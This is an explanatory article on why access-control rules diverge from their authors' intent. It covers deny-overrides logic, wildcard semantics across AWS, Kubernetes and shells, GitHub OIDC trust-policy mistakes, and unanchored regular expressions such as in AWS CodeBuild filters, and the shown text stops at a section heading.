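# When the Author of an Access Rule and the Engine That Evaluates It Disagree

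## What a rule's author means and what the engine computes

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides who may do what with which resource, such as who may open a file, restart a server or read a patient's record. In most systems, a person called the policy author writes a set of rules called a policy, and a program called the policy engine applies it to each request and returns allow or deny. The author has a purpose in mind, but the engine works only from the text of the rules and a description of the request. The two can therefore disagree without any visible fault, because a valid policy on a normally running engine can still give some requests an answer the author would not have given.

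### From request to decision

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, handles access requests. When a service receives a request, it generates a request context, the set of fields available to the engine. The context includes the principal (the user or program making the request), the action and the resource, and may include details such as the network address.

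The engine then matches this context against each rule. A rule applies only if it lists the principal, the action and the resource, and all its conditions hold. Each rule has an effect, allow or deny, and the engine combines the effects of all the rules that match. At AWS, a deny overrides any number of allows, whatever the order of the rules. If no rule matches, the default is to deny.

The engine allows exactly the requests in *A* minus *D*, where *A* is the set of requests that match at least one allow rule and *D* is the set that match at least one deny rule.

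In its manual, AWS calls a refusal by default an implicit deny and a refusal by a matching rule an explicit deny. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* explains that adding an allow rule can override an implicit deny but not an explicit one.

One request often falls under several policies by different authors. In the evaluation order that AWS (2025) documents, the engine first checks every applicable policy for an explicit deny. It then evaluates organization-wide policies, policies attached to the resource, policies attached to the user, and further limits on the user or the session. For some kinds of principal, an allow attached to the resource is enough even if the user's own policy contains none. Each policy's author therefore controls only part of the outcome.

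### Two sets of requests

For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed thirteen people who administer access to buildings and file systems. They used the interviews to distinguish *intended policy*, which people believe should be in force, from *implemented policy*, which the technology enforces. To express this distinction with sets, let *I* be the requests the author means to allow and *E* the requests the engine allows. A request in *E* but not in *I* is an unintended allow, and a request in *I* but not in *E* is an unintended deny.

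An invented example shows both. A housing association keeps its papers in one folder, and the author wants staff to be able to read the finished minutes of general meetings and nothing else. The policy has two rules:

- Allow staff to read any file whose name begins with "minutes".
- Deny staff the reading of any file whose name contains "draft".

The engine denies by default, and deny overrides allow.

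| No. | Request | Author means | Engine returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff member reads `minutes-march` | allow | allow | agreement |
| 2 | Staff member reads `minutes-april` | allow | allow | agreement |
| 3 | Staff member reads `minutes-may-draft` | deny | deny | agreement |
| 4 | Staff member reads `minutes-pay-committee` (confidential) | deny | allow | unintended allow |
| 5 | Staff member reads `minutes-draft-bylaws` (finished minutes of a general meeting about draft bylaws) | allow | deny | unintended deny |
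| 6 | Staff member reads `minutes-june-v0` (unfinished) | deny | allow | unintended allow |
| 7 | Staff member reads `agm-minutes` (finished minutes of the annual general meeting) | allow | deny | unintended deny |
| 8 | Staff member reads `budget` | deny | deny | agreement |
| 9 | Staff member edits `minutes-march` | deny | deny | agreement |
| 10 | Visitor reads `minutes-march` | deny | deny | agreement |

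Here *I* consists of requests 1, 2, 5 and 7, and *E* consists of requests 1, 2, 4 and 6. Both sets have four members, so counting permissions would not reveal the disagreement. Testing the obvious cases would not reveal it either, because the author and engine agree on those.

### The same slip in an allow rule and in a deny rule

Each of the four errors in the table comes from a pattern that covers too much or too little. The allow pattern is too broad for request 4 because it covers a committee the author was not thinking of, so the engine wrongly permits the request. The deny pattern is too broad for request 5, where "draft" describes the bylaws and not the minutes, so the engine wrongly blocks it. Both patterns are also too narrow in places. The allow pattern misses `agm-minutes`, so the engine wrongly blocks request 7, and the deny pattern misses a draft labelled "v0", so the engine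 wrongly permits request 6.

This follows from the formula *A* minus *D*, since enlarging *A* can only add to what the engine allows and enlarging *D* can only reduce it. The formula also means that one error can hide another, because an overly broad allow rule does no harm as long as a deny rule happens to cover the excess.

Negation again reverses whether a failed match grants or refuses access. Istio, software that controls traffic between the services that make up an application, supports rules that match "every path except these". Istio's *Security Best Practices* recommends that allow rules list the paths they permit and that deny rules list only the paths they exempt. Under either pattern, Istio refuses a request if its path unexpectedly fails to match the list. The advice does not help when an entry is too broad, since a broad exemption from a deny rule lets through as much as an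 equally broad allow rule.

### Ways of combining rules

AWS's scheme is one of several in common use. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, list the main ones:

- **Deny overrides allow.** A single matching deny rule settles the matter.
- **First match.** The author puts the rules in order, and the earlier rule wins. Firewalls commonly work this way.
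- **Most specific wins.** A rule about one user beats a rule about a group, and a rule about a file beats a rule about the folder that contains it.
- **Most recent wins.** The newer rule beats the older one.

Some languages let the author choose how conflicting rules are combined. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language* (XACML), a standard for writing policies, offers deny-overrides, first-applicable and permit-overrides. Under permit-overrides, a single allow is decisive. ITU's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024) lists twelve combining algorithms in its contents, four of them legacy versions.

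The housing association's two rules give different results under different schemes. Under first match, with the allow rule at the top, the engine would decide request 5 correctly but expose a real draft on request 3. Specificity could not decide either case because neither file pattern lies inside the other, so the engine would need a second scheme as a fallback. The default matters just as much. If the engine allowed any request that no rule matched, it would decide request 7 correctly, but requests 8, 9 and 10 would become unintended allows.

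Reeder and colleagues measured how much the scheme for resolving rule conflicts affects people who write rules. They gave 54 technical students tasks in a simulated Windows file system. In Windows, a deny rule wins when the conflicting rules differ only in whom they cover, and otherwise the rule for the more specific resource wins. Two groups of 18 students used the same on-screen grid of permissions, one with the Windows scheme and one with a scheme that tried specificity first and fell back on deny. Across the six tasks that involved rule conflicts, the specificity group completed 70.4% correctly and the Windows group 41.7%.

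In one task, students had to give file access to Jana, a teaching assistant who belonged to two groups, one allowed access to the file and one denied it. The natural solution is to add a rule allowing Jana access. This works when more specific rules take precedence, and 89% of students succeeded under that scheme. Under the Windows scheme, the group's deny rule still overrides Jana's allow rule, and 11% succeeded.

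The Windows scheme did better, however, in a task where a group's deny was supposed to override one member's existing permissions. The success rate was 88% with the Windows scheme and 50% with specificity. The overall figures therefore depend on the mix of tasks, and the researchers had no data on how often each kind comes up in real work. They also note that no scheme can always pick the intended rule, because the author's intention is not available to it.

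### Why one kind of error stays silent

People complain about unintended denies because they cannot open files they need, but someone who can open too many files loses nothing by it and may never find out. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made this a reason to grant access only by explicit permission. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to result in a refusal, which people detect quickly, while a mistake in one that excludes people tends to result in access, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". But an allow rule that is too broad also fails silently, as request 4 shows.

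Repairs can make the imbalance worse. *Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, cites an earlier study of how system administrators resolve mistaken refusals. In 38.1% of the cases, the fix introduced a security misconfiguration. In one case on a web forum, the top-voted answer was to turn off the server's access control altogether. Every complaint about a refusal gives an administrator a reason to widen *E*, and hardly anyone complains that access is too broad.

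When administrators do find excess access, it is often by chance or in an occasional review. One administrator told Bauer and colleagues that a few times a year, someone sees a person in a room and writes to ask whether that person has access to it. Two others check each door's access list once or twice a year and occasionally find people who should not be on it.

Refusals can still do harm. According to Istio, an unexpected denial can cause service outages. Massacci, a later critic of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, treats "denied access is safe" as a hypothesis whose truth depends on the system's purpose.

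### Three sources of disagreement

A wrong decision looks the same whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause.

The author may have misread the policy language. Saltzer and Schroeder expected errors wherever people have to translate their picture of what needs protecting into a very different notation. In an example from Backes and colleagues, the policy for a university course uses wildcards (symbols that stand for any text) to let everyone read everything in the course folder, then denies students the answer sheet. This looks right to an author thinking of students and teaching assistants. But the engine, as documented, also applies the first rule to people with no connection to the university and to files such as the class roster, so the folder is open to the public.

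The author may also understand the language but picture the request wrongly. At AWS, a person can take on a role, a set of permissions that different people can use in turn. The principal in the resulting request is the role session, not the role, and AWS applies different limits to permissions granted to each. The documentation of Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, has a simpler case. A rule permits the user "alice", by which its author means a particular person. Alice leaves, another Alice joins and receives the same username, and any old rule that nobody removed now applies to the newcomer, because the request context identifies the user by that string of characters. Istio describes a case in which the proxy that enforces the rules and the application behind it interpret the same web address differently. The usual fix is to convert addresses to one standard form before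 the engine evaluates them.

Finally, the engine may depart from its own documentation. Cedar's developers treat preventing this as their responsibility and leave the correctness of policies to users. They maintain a formal model of the language in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and have proved properties of the model, such as that it denies requests by default. Automated tests compare the model's behavior with that of the engine people run. This comparison needs an exact specification, which not every language has. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson note that the XACML standard defines its semantics in natural language, so two engines can disagree about an unusual case while each follows a reasonable reading of the text.

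### The set that nobody writes down

*E* can in principle be inspected, because the rules are on file and anyone with access to the engine can send it requests. *I* is usually not written down, and the person who enters the rules often doesn't know it. Bauer and colleagues found that the people who decide on access are typically not the people who enter the rules. Those who decide often cannot see the rules in force, and those who enter the rules often do not know the reasons for them. Six interviewees described staff changes that should have led to rule changes but that nobody had reported to them. A network administrator said that his memory was his organization's most complete documentation, and his manager had started to worry about what would happen if he had an accident.

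More than one person's intent may also be involved. An employee may want to share files with a friend at a competing company, while the employer wants to prevent it.

Researchers have therefore had little to compare *E* with. In *Escape From the Matrix*, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2009) observed that much work had gone into policy languages and their analysis, but relatively little into what people say when they define a policy. Researchers can reconstruct *I* on a small scale. In *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2008) worked out users' ideal policies and compared them with the policies those users had put in place, first with physical keys and then with a smartphone system. The smartphone policies came closer to the ideal.

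That approach works for requests people have thought about. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that some resources in a large system will get too little thought, and a rule's author may never have formed an intention about those. Whoever wrote the housing association's rule may have had no view about the pay committee's minutes until someone asked.

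## Wildcards in names and paths

Policy authors usually write a pattern with a wildcard, such as `minutes*`, instead of listing every resource by name. The engine needs an exact definition of what text the wildcard can match, and that definition differs between engines.

### What `*` and `?` match

In the AWS policy language, as Backes and colleagues define it, `*` matches any number of characters and `?` matches exactly one. AWS identifies each resource by an Amazon Resource Name, a string of segments separated by colons. In Amazon's file storage service, the last segment holds the name of a bucket (a top-level container) followed by the name of a file. File names often contain slashes, which make them look like folder paths, but the engine treats a slash like any other character.

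AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* gives the pattern `amzn-s3-demo-bucket/*/test/*` as an example. It matches `amzn-s3-demo-bucket/1/test/object.jpg`, but also `amzn-s3-demo-bucket/1/2/3/test/4/object.jpg` and names with nothing between the first two slashes. It does not match `amzn-s3-demo-bucket/test/object.jpg`, because that name has one slash before "test" and the pattern requires two.

Anyone used to a Unix shell may expect `*` to stop at a slash, because each `*` in a shell file path covers one folder level. The Policy Service that Oracle documents lets `*` match across slashes, as AWS does, but it has no `?`, and a final `*` straight after a slash must match at least one character. The table omits the fixed prefix of the AWS names.

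| Written pattern | AWS | Oracle's Policy Service | Unix shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `site/*/test` | `site/1/test` and `site/1/2/test` | `site/1/test` and `site/1/2/test` | `site/1/test` only |
| `site/*` | everything under `site/` at any depth, and `site/` itself | everything under `site/` at any depth, but not `site` itself | only what lies directly in `site` |
| `site/page?` | `site/page1`, not `site/page10` | `?` is not a wildcard | `site/page1`, not `site/page10` |

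Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a cluster of machines, has a narrower form of wildcard. In its rules about web paths, `*` works as a suffix, according to its *Using RBAC Authorization*. The pattern `/healthz/*` covers every path below `/healthz`, and the example in that document lists `/healthz` separately.

### Patterns that cover more than the author pictured

It is easy to leave the delimiter out of a prefix by mistake. Suppose a photography club wants to give its members access to the bucket `club-photos` and the files in it. AWS treats the bucket and its files as separate resources, so the rule needs two entries, `club-photos` and `club-photos/*`. The single pattern `club-photos*` covers both, but it also covers a bucket called `club-photos-unsorted` and everything inside, and whoever creates that bucket may never have seen the rule.

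A wildcard can also span more levels than the author intended. For example, a school stores one timetable per class and allows parents to read `classes/*/timetable`. On AWS, that pattern also matches `classes/3b/staff/timetable`. A `*` at the end of a colon-separated segment can match text beyond the next colon. AWS recommends keeping wildcards within segments.

An author may also make the opposite mistake and expect `*` to match slashes in an engine where it does not. The resulting pattern is too narrow, so a deny rule that uses it leaves the deeper folders open.

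In the principal field, which identifies who is asking, AWS does not accept `*` for part of a name, so an author cannot write "everyone whose name begins with sales". A lone `*` in an allow rule attached to a resource means everyone, including anonymous visitors. An author who uses it to share a file with everyone in the office therefore makes the file public. AWS strongly recommends against this use of `*` unless the author intends public access, and otherwise advises naming the principals and adding conditions.

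A rule can also become too broad after it is written. Kubernetes uses role-based access control (RBAC), in which a role lists the resource types and actions it permits. A `*` in either list covers everything of that kind, current and future. Suppose an administrator allows a status dashboard to read `*` in a group that contains only printers and screens. If a colleague adds a resource type for door codes to the same group a year later, the dashboard can read those too, even though nobody edited the rule.

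Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises against wildcards for this reason. Kubernetes roles also have no deny rules, so an administrator cannot use one to remove the extra access. If the administrator had listed printers and screens by name, the dashboard would simply not have shown the new type.

### Cloud roles that trust GitHub workflows

In 2023 several groups of security researchers documented errors of this kind in cloud roles that trust GitHub. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, each owned by a user or organization. Its Actions service runs automated jobs called workflows, which often need access to the owner's cloud account, for example to install a new version of a program.

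Since 2021 GitHub has offered a way to do this without a permanent key. GitHub gives the job a short-lived signed token, which the cloud provider exchanges for temporary credentials. The token's subject field describes the job in a single string, such as `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/main`, which gives the organization, repository and branch (a line of development within the repository). The cloud role's trust policy specifies which subjects the role accepts. GitHub issues tokens to all its customers from the same address, so a valid signature shows only that a job ran on GitHub. In the usual AWS setup, only the policy's condition on the subject distinguishes one customer's jobs from another's.

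Policy authors often meant to admit every repository in their own organization. For the organization `example-bakery`, the pattern is `repo:example-bakery/*`. Rezonate's *From GitHub to Account Takeover* describes policies that omitted the slash, as in `repo:example-bakery*`. That pattern also admits any other organization whose name begins with `example-bakery`, and the policy author can't control who registers such names. Other trust policies had no condition on the subject and accepted any job on GitHub.

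The published counts are thin:

- Rezonate tested about 1,500 roles and service accounts on AWS and Google Cloud and found dozens with no subject condition. For the misplaced wildcard it tested 20 organizations at random and found one. A result of one in twenty is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. Google Cloud did not support wildcards in these conditions, so this particular slip could not occur there.
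- Datadog's *No keys attached* (2023) started from more than 500 AWS roles in over 275 accounts. Those are the roles it collected for testing. It found "a number" of them open and gave no total.
- Rijal, Nipper and Emek, in *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*, report that they expected to find one or two bad roles. Within hours they had found several organizations with the problem, and some of the roles were in AWS's own repositories. A missing check on the subject was the most common error.

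Rezonate and Datadog drew their samples from publicly searchable code on GitHub, so their figures are weak evidence about cloud roles in general. They still show that not only beginners made the error. The sample policy that Rijal and colleagues offer as secure also lacks a delimiter, in this case after the repository name, so by their description it admits any repository whose name begins with the given name. This does less harm, because the organization controls which repositories it creates.

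AWS now rejects the crudest versions. According to AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)*, a trust policy for GitHub must test the subject against a value that isn't made up only of wildcards. Wiz's *A security community success story of mitigating a misconfiguration* describes a September 6, 2023 email in which AWS announced that customers could no longer create such policies, but Datadog dates the restriction to June 2025. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* describes similar checks for other services that issue tokens to all their customers from one address, including GitLab and Terraform Cloud. AWS does not apply these checks to an existing role until someone edits its trust policy.

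As documented, the check would still accept `repo:example-bakery*`, because it tests the subject and is more than a bare wildcard. The form on AWS's website accepts no wildcards in the organization's name, but it fills in `*` for the repository and the branch if the author leaves those boxes empty.

In February 2026, AWS (2026) announced that trust policies can test more fields from tokens issued by GitHub and three other providers as separate conditions. A policy author can then compare one field with one value, and has less need to write a pattern for the subject string, which combines several facts.

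GitHub changed the string because names can pass to new owners. If an organization gives up its name and somebody else registers it, the new owner's jobs carry the old owner's subject, and even a condition with no wildcard accepts them. This is the problem of the second Alice, with organizations instead of employees. Skverer (2026), in *Sub:jugation*, checked the GitHub names trusted by the AWS roles that his company monitors and found that 14% were no longer registered. For Microsoft Azure, the figure was 24%.

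GitHub (2026) now adds a permanent number to both the owner name and the repository name, as in `repo:octocat@123456/my-repo@456789:ref:refs/heads/main`. Repositories created, renamed or transferred after July 15, 2026 get the new format automatically, and owners of older ones can opt in. An earlier version of the format joined each name and number with a hyphen. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* points out that organization names can contain hyphens, so two owners could have had the same string.

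The more careful pattern `repo:octocat/*` does not match subjects in the new format, because `@` now follows the name where the pattern has a slash. Jobs that relied on it fail until someone updates the policy. The British Ministry of Justice's *OIDC immutable subjects* similarly warns that every repository that switches needs a corresponding update in Microsoft's identity service. The overly broad `repo:octocat*` still matches, so no failed job prompts its author to review it.

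### Why searching for the asterisk is not enough

Because so many of these errors involve `*`, one simple test is to search the rules for that character. Some AWS customers wrote similar checks, which Backes and colleagues call helpful but unsound, meaning that a policy can pass the check and still have the fault.

In one example, the UK's Government Digital Service wrote a trust policy that named one repository and one branch and contained no wildcard. But the condition on the subject and a second condition were in two blocks with the same label, and Terraform, which generated the final policy, kept only the later block. The policy in force had no condition on the subject, so any workflow on GitHub could take on the role, which could read and change backup copies of the government's code, some of it private. Datadog reported this in May 2023. The Government Digital Service fixed it in less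 than 26 hours and found no sign of exploitation in its logs. Wiz found the same mistake in a tutorial near the top of its search results, so other people had probably copied it.

Other broad rules contain no `*` because the language has another way to express "all". In Kubernetes, a rule can list the resources it covers by name, and an empty list means every name. The group `system:authenticated` covers every user who has logged in. AWS explains that a principal ending in `:root` stands for the whole account, though it looks like one powerful user. The account's administrators can then pass the access on to others.

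Searching for rules that lack a subject condition does not find every unsafe rule, because the field that must be restricted varies by service. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* reviews more than twenty services that connect to AWS through OIDC. For Microsoft Defender, the rule must restrict the session name, and a rule that checks only the usual fields can still admit other customers.

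The search also flags wildcards that do no harm. Some AWS actions can't be limited to individual resources, and for those AWS requires `*` in the resource field. A deny rule for every principal except one named user needs `*` in the principal field, where it keeps people out. Sometimes `*` is just a literal character. The AWS condition operator `StringLike` interprets it as a wildcard, while `StringEquals` compares the text exactly. A sample policy in Skverer's article puts a pattern ending in `*` under `StringEquals`, where it would match no real subject and would lock out the jobs it is supposed to admit.

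An administrator who gets many such false alarms has to check each one against the rest of the policy, including its conditions and any deny rules. Backes and colleagues mention other customers who tried to list every possible request and test the policy on each one. They quickly found this unworkable because a single `*` can match more names than anyone could list. A logic solver doesn't need such a list because it treats each pattern as a constraint on strings.

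## Regular expressions that match part of a string

A wildcard pattern in an AWS policy has to match the whole name. The pattern `club-photos` matches only that name, and an author who wants to allow extra text has to add `*`. Many programs that use regular expressions, a richer notation for patterns, instead accept any string that contains a match, so the author has to add symbols to keep extra text out.

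In a regular expression, most letters and digits stand for themselves. A dot stands for any single character, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and `*` means the item before it can occur zero or more times. As a regular expression, `minutes*` means "minute" followed by zero or more s's.

### Searching and matching in full

A program can apply a regular expression either as a search, which succeeds if any part of the string fits the pattern, or as a full match, which succeeds only if the whole string does. LMU's *Regular Expressions*, a set of university teaching notes, starts with the search, in which the pattern `hello` matches any string that contains "hello".

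Two symbols called anchors restrict where a pattern can match. `^` matches only at the start of the string and `$` only at the end, so `^hello$` matches "hello" but not "hello again".

Suppose a museum admits two volunteers to its picture archive by badge number. The policy author enters `4471|5208`, meaning badge 4471 or 5208. If the engine looks for a match anywhere in the badge number, it also admits badge 44719, which contains 4471. The author is unlikely to notice, because both volunteers get in and a visitor with badge 6120 does not. If all badges had four digits when the author wrote the rule, it was correct until the museum issued its first five-digit badge.

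The expression `^4471|5208$` has an anchor at each end but can still match only part of a string. The vertical bar splits the whole expression, including the anchors, so the engine accepts anything that begins with 4471 or ends with 5208. To apply both anchors to each alternative, the rule's author needs parentheses: `^(4471|5208)$`.

| Badge | No anchors | Anchors without parentheses | Anchors and parentheses |
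|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | allow | allow | allow |
| 5208 | allow | allow | allow |
| 44719 | allow | allow | deny |
| 94471 | allow | deny | deny |
| 52083 | allow | deny | deny |
| 95208 | allow | allow | deny |
| 6120 | deny | deny | deny |

The mistake in the middle column is the hardest to catch by testing, because the pattern still rejects some of the wrong badges. If a third volunteer were added, the pattern would become `^4471|5208|6630$`, which has no anchor at all on 5208.

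Whether a rule's author needs anchors to force a full match depends on the software. *Why Aren't Regular Expressions a Lingua Franca?* (Davis, Michael and colleagues, 2021) reports that regular expression engines generally look for a match anywhere in the string by default. Many libraries also offer full matching, and some policy engines always require it.

| Software | Function or field | What has to fit the pattern |
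|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | `test` | any part |
| Go | `MatchString` | any part |
| Python | `re.search` | any part |
| Python | `re.match` | a part that starts at the beginning |
| Python | `re.fullmatch` | the whole string |
| Java | `find` | any part |
| Java | `matches` | the whole string |
| Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine | `regex.match` | any part |
| Common Expression Language, which Kubernetes uses for some rules | `matches` | any part |
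| Envoy, the proxy that Istio uses | `safe_regex` | the whole string |

Function names are little help in telling whether a regular expression must match the whole string or only part of it. "Match" means three different things in Python, Java and Open Policy Agent, and `matches` is stricter in Java than in the Common Expression Language. Cedar's users don't face this question because Cedar has no regular expressions, but people who write rules for AI agents sometimes do.

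The opposite error is to expect a search and get a full match. The housing association wanted to deny access to any file with "draft" in its name. The pattern `draft` does this in an engine that searches. In an engine that requires a full match, it covers only a file named exactly "draft", so staff can read every other file with "draft" in its name. The advice to always add anchors is therefore good for a list of approved values but bad for a deny rule that should catch a word anywhere.

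### The CodeBuild filters

In January 2026, AWS disclosed that it had left out the anchors in some of its own projects. Its CodeBuild service compiles and tests software, and can start a build in response to an event in a GitHub repository. GitHub reports each event in an automatic message called a webhook, and filters in the CodeBuild project determine which events start a build. The filters matter for security because a build runs code, sometimes from a stranger's proposed change, and may have access to the project's credentials. One filter tests the account ID of the user who caused the event.

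AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), published on January 15 as bulletin 2026-002, lists four AWS-managed repositories in which this filter was too broad:

- `aws-sdk-js-v3`, the toolkit for using AWS from JavaScript
- `aws-lc`, a cryptographic library
- `amazon-corretto-crypto-provider`, which supplies cryptography to Java programs
- `awslabs/open-data-registry`, a catalog of public datasets

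The filters were supposed to limit builds to a few trusted GitHub accounts. InfoQ's *Two Missing Characters* explains that the filters lacked `^` and `$`, so an account also passed if its ID contained a trusted account's ID.

Researchers at the security company Wiz reported the problem on August 25, 2025, and AWS added the anchors two days later. It also replaced credentials, added protections for builds that hold them, and checked all its other open-source repositories for the same error.

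The researchers had shown that they could commit code to one of the four repositories. AWS found that no inappropriate code entered any of them during the research and that customers' systems were unaffected. After reviewing its own logs, it concluded that nobody else had used the flaw. The damage could have been much greater because, as InfoQ points out, the JavaScript toolkit is part of the website customers use to manage their AWS accounts.

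AWS calls the errors misconfigurations of the individual projects and says CodeBuild itself was not at fault. The engine did behave as documented, because the manual states that the account filter takes a regular expression. But the field is easy to mistake for a list of IDs. In the examples in AWS's *GitHub webhook events*, each filter has a type and a `pattern`. The pattern is a comma-separated list of plain values, such as `PULL_REQUEST_CREATED, PULL_REQUEST_UPDATED`, when the type is "event", but a regular expression when the type is "account ID". An ID contains only digits, so it doesn't look like a regular expression.

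The manual's own example could mislead a careful reader. It limits builds to changes by one specified user, and its pattern is the placeholder `actor-account-id`, without anchors. AWS does use anchors elsewhere on the page, where it writes a branch as `^refs/heads/main$` and a pair of folders as `^src/.+|^test/.+`, with a `^` for each alternative. A separate AWS advice page recommends account filters for public repositories but doesn't mention anchors. A post on the AWS security blog gives the correct form for a list of trusted accounts, `^(12345678|87654321|11223344)$`.

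### The same omission in an exclusion filter

CodeBuild can also invert a filter, so that a matching event does not start a build. AWS's *Filter GitHub webhook events (CloudFormation)* gives an example in which builds start for pull requests (proposed changes) from any user "who does not have account ID `12345`". The pattern is `12345`, again without anchors, so the filter also ignores pull requests from accounts 123456 and 912345. The missing anchors cause an unintended deny, and the affected contributors probably won't know why their builds never start. The example was still on the page in June 2026, five months after the bulletin.

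The next filter group in that example has a different problem. According to the text, it covers pushes (uploads of changes) to files whose names match `READ_ME`, but the filter's invert setting is on, so the rule excludes those files.

Another common mistake is to forget that a dot matches any character. For projects with public repositories, AWS suggests excluding changes to the build instructions file with the pattern `^buildspec.yml$`, which also matches `buildspec-yml`. This hardly matters in an exclusion filter, where the worst outcome is a missing build for an oddly named file. But in an allow rule for web addresses, `^files.example.org$` would also accept `files-example.org`, which could belong to somebody else. Writing the dot as `\.` ensures that it matches only a literal dot.

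### The same pattern in another language

Even correctly placed anchors can mean different things in different languages. In Ruby, `^` matches at the start of every line and `$` at the end of every line, so `^4471$` accepts a text of several lines if one of them is 4471. Many other engines have an optional mode that does the same. In the other seven languages that Davis and colleagues tested, `^` matches by default only at the start of the whole text. In Python's default mode, `$` matches at the end of the text and also just before a final line break.

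Ruby has separate anchors for the whole text, including `\A` for its start, but these do not work in every language either. JavaScript reads `\Ab\Z` as the letters "AbZ". An allow rule with these symbols would refuse nearly everyone, and a deny rule would refuse almost no one. Davis and colleagues found this notation in 31 JavaScript packages, whose developers probably meant the symbols as anchors.

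To measure how common such differences are, the researchers collected 537,806 distinct regular expressions from 193,524 software projects in eight languages. They generated test strings for each one, typically more than two thousand, and compared the results in every language that accepted the pattern. For 15.4% of the patterns, at least two languages gave different results on some string. Many of those differences were only in which part of the string matched, which rarely matters to a rule that only allows or denies. For 8.1% of the patterns, some string matched in one language but not in another.

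The 8.1% figure counts a pattern if any two of the eight languages disagree on any test string, and the researchers chose the strings to explore unusual cases. It is therefore not the rate at which a rule copied from one language to another would go wrong. The researchers also tested language versions from 2019 or earlier. Their finding that the documentation left more than half of the unusual behaviors unspecified is more useful to a policy author, who could discover those behaviors only by testing.

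There is still no common standard for deciding which language is right. Çakar, Lee and Davis (2026), in *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines*, surveyed 22 engines and describe each as having its own dialect. They also classified 1,007 bugs in 11 of the engines that developers install separately from a programming language. Of these bugs, 35% were semantic, meaning that the engine gave a wrong result without necessarily crashing. Users had reported 82% of the bugs, which suggests that the engines' own tests miss many of them.

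### How people read and write these patterns

*Regexes are Hard* (Michael, Donohue and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 279 professional developers and interviewed 17 of them. Among the respondents, 65% agreed that regular expressions were daunting when they were learning to program, and 70% disagreed that such expressions were more readable than other code. Some chose regular expressions because they wrongly believed that a pattern works the same way in every language.

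In the survey by Davis and colleagues, 47% of 158 developers said that how they designed a pattern did not depend on the language. Only 21% were confident that they had never reused a pattern across languages. The two papers share a survey, so they are not independent evidence. The researchers recruited many participants through their own contacts and internet forums, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

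Developers may find it harder to think of strings to test a pattern on than to read the pattern. *Exploring tools and strategies used during regular expression composition tasks* cites earlier studies in which developers could accurately tell whether a given string matched. Notation has some influence on how easily a pattern is understood. *Exploring Regular Expression Comprehension*, by Chapman, Wang and Stolee, used 42 pairs of equivalent but differently written patterns and 180 participants to look for forms that are hard to understand. But the developers who spoke to Michael and colleagues had trouble imagining unusual inputs. One based his tests on everything he could get from the running system and admitted that this could not cover every case. Similarly, the person who wrote the museum's rule could probably have said, if asked, whether `4471|5208` matches 44719 in a search.

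Wang, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Regular Expression Bugs*, examined 356 bugs that developers had fixed in projects run by Apache, Mozilla, Facebook and Google. In 165 of them, the regular expression itself behaved incorrectly:

| Fault | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Rejected valid strings | 102 |
| Accepted invalid strings | 36 |
| Did both | 17 |
| Extracted the wrong text | 9 |
| Unknown | 1 |

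The researchers conclude that developers write patterns that are too narrow three times as often as patterns that are too broad. Their sample can't establish that, because it contains only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed, and wrongful refusals are easier to notice than wrongful acceptances. Developers made 51% of the fixes without changing the tests.

Developers can also copy an existing pattern or ask a language model for one. *Is Reuse All You Need?* (Çakar, Burmane and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on tasks drawn from a collection of 55,137. Each task includes example strings that the pattern should accept or reject.

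| Method | Accuracy on full-match tasks | Accuracy on partial-match tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a pattern from a database | 98.11% | 65.13% |
| OpenAI's model o3-mini | 97.11% | 74.88% |
| RFixer, a program that repairs patterns from examples | 88.00% | 55.88% |

Language models have improved a great deal since o3-mini, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But all three methods, including the database search, which uses no language model, did much worse when the pattern had to match only part of a string.

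## Missing fields, undefined values and errors

Wildcards and regular expressions both need a string to match against, but a rule sometimes refers to a field that the request context does not contain. The engine still has to return a decision, so its designers have to choose what a condition on a missing field evaluates to.

Fields go missing for ordinary reasons. Some exist only for certain kinds of request. For example, AWS includes the issue time of temporary credentials in the request context only if the requester is using such credentials. Others are optional, like many parameters of an AI agent's tool calls, or are empty in old records. A misspelled field name in a rule has the same effect, because no request contains a field with that name.

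### False, true, undefined or an error

Suppose a community workshop lets members book its machines. Each member's record has a status, "active" or "suspended", unless the member joined before the workshop bought its current software. The policy author could write an allow rule for active members, or allow all members and add a deny rule for suspended ones. The two policies give the same results for everyone who has a status, but for a member without one, the result depends on the engine.

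| Value of the condition when status is missing | Allow if status is "active" | Allow all members, but deny if status is "suspended" |
|---|---|---|
| False | refuse | allow |
| True | allow | refuse |
| Undefined, so the rule does not apply | refuse | allow |
| Error, and the engine skips the rule | refuse | allow |
| Error, which the engine returns instead of a decision | the calling program decides | the calling program decides |

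In three of the five rows, the engine fails closed on the allow rule and open on the deny rule, because a rule that does not apply makes *A* smaller in the first case and *D* smaller in the second. Whether an engine fails open or closed can therefore differ between the rules of a single policy, so one answer for the whole engine is not enough.

False and undefined look the same in this table, but they can differ once the author adds a "not". Negating false gives true, while the result of negating undefined depends on the language.

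### How AWS treats a missing field

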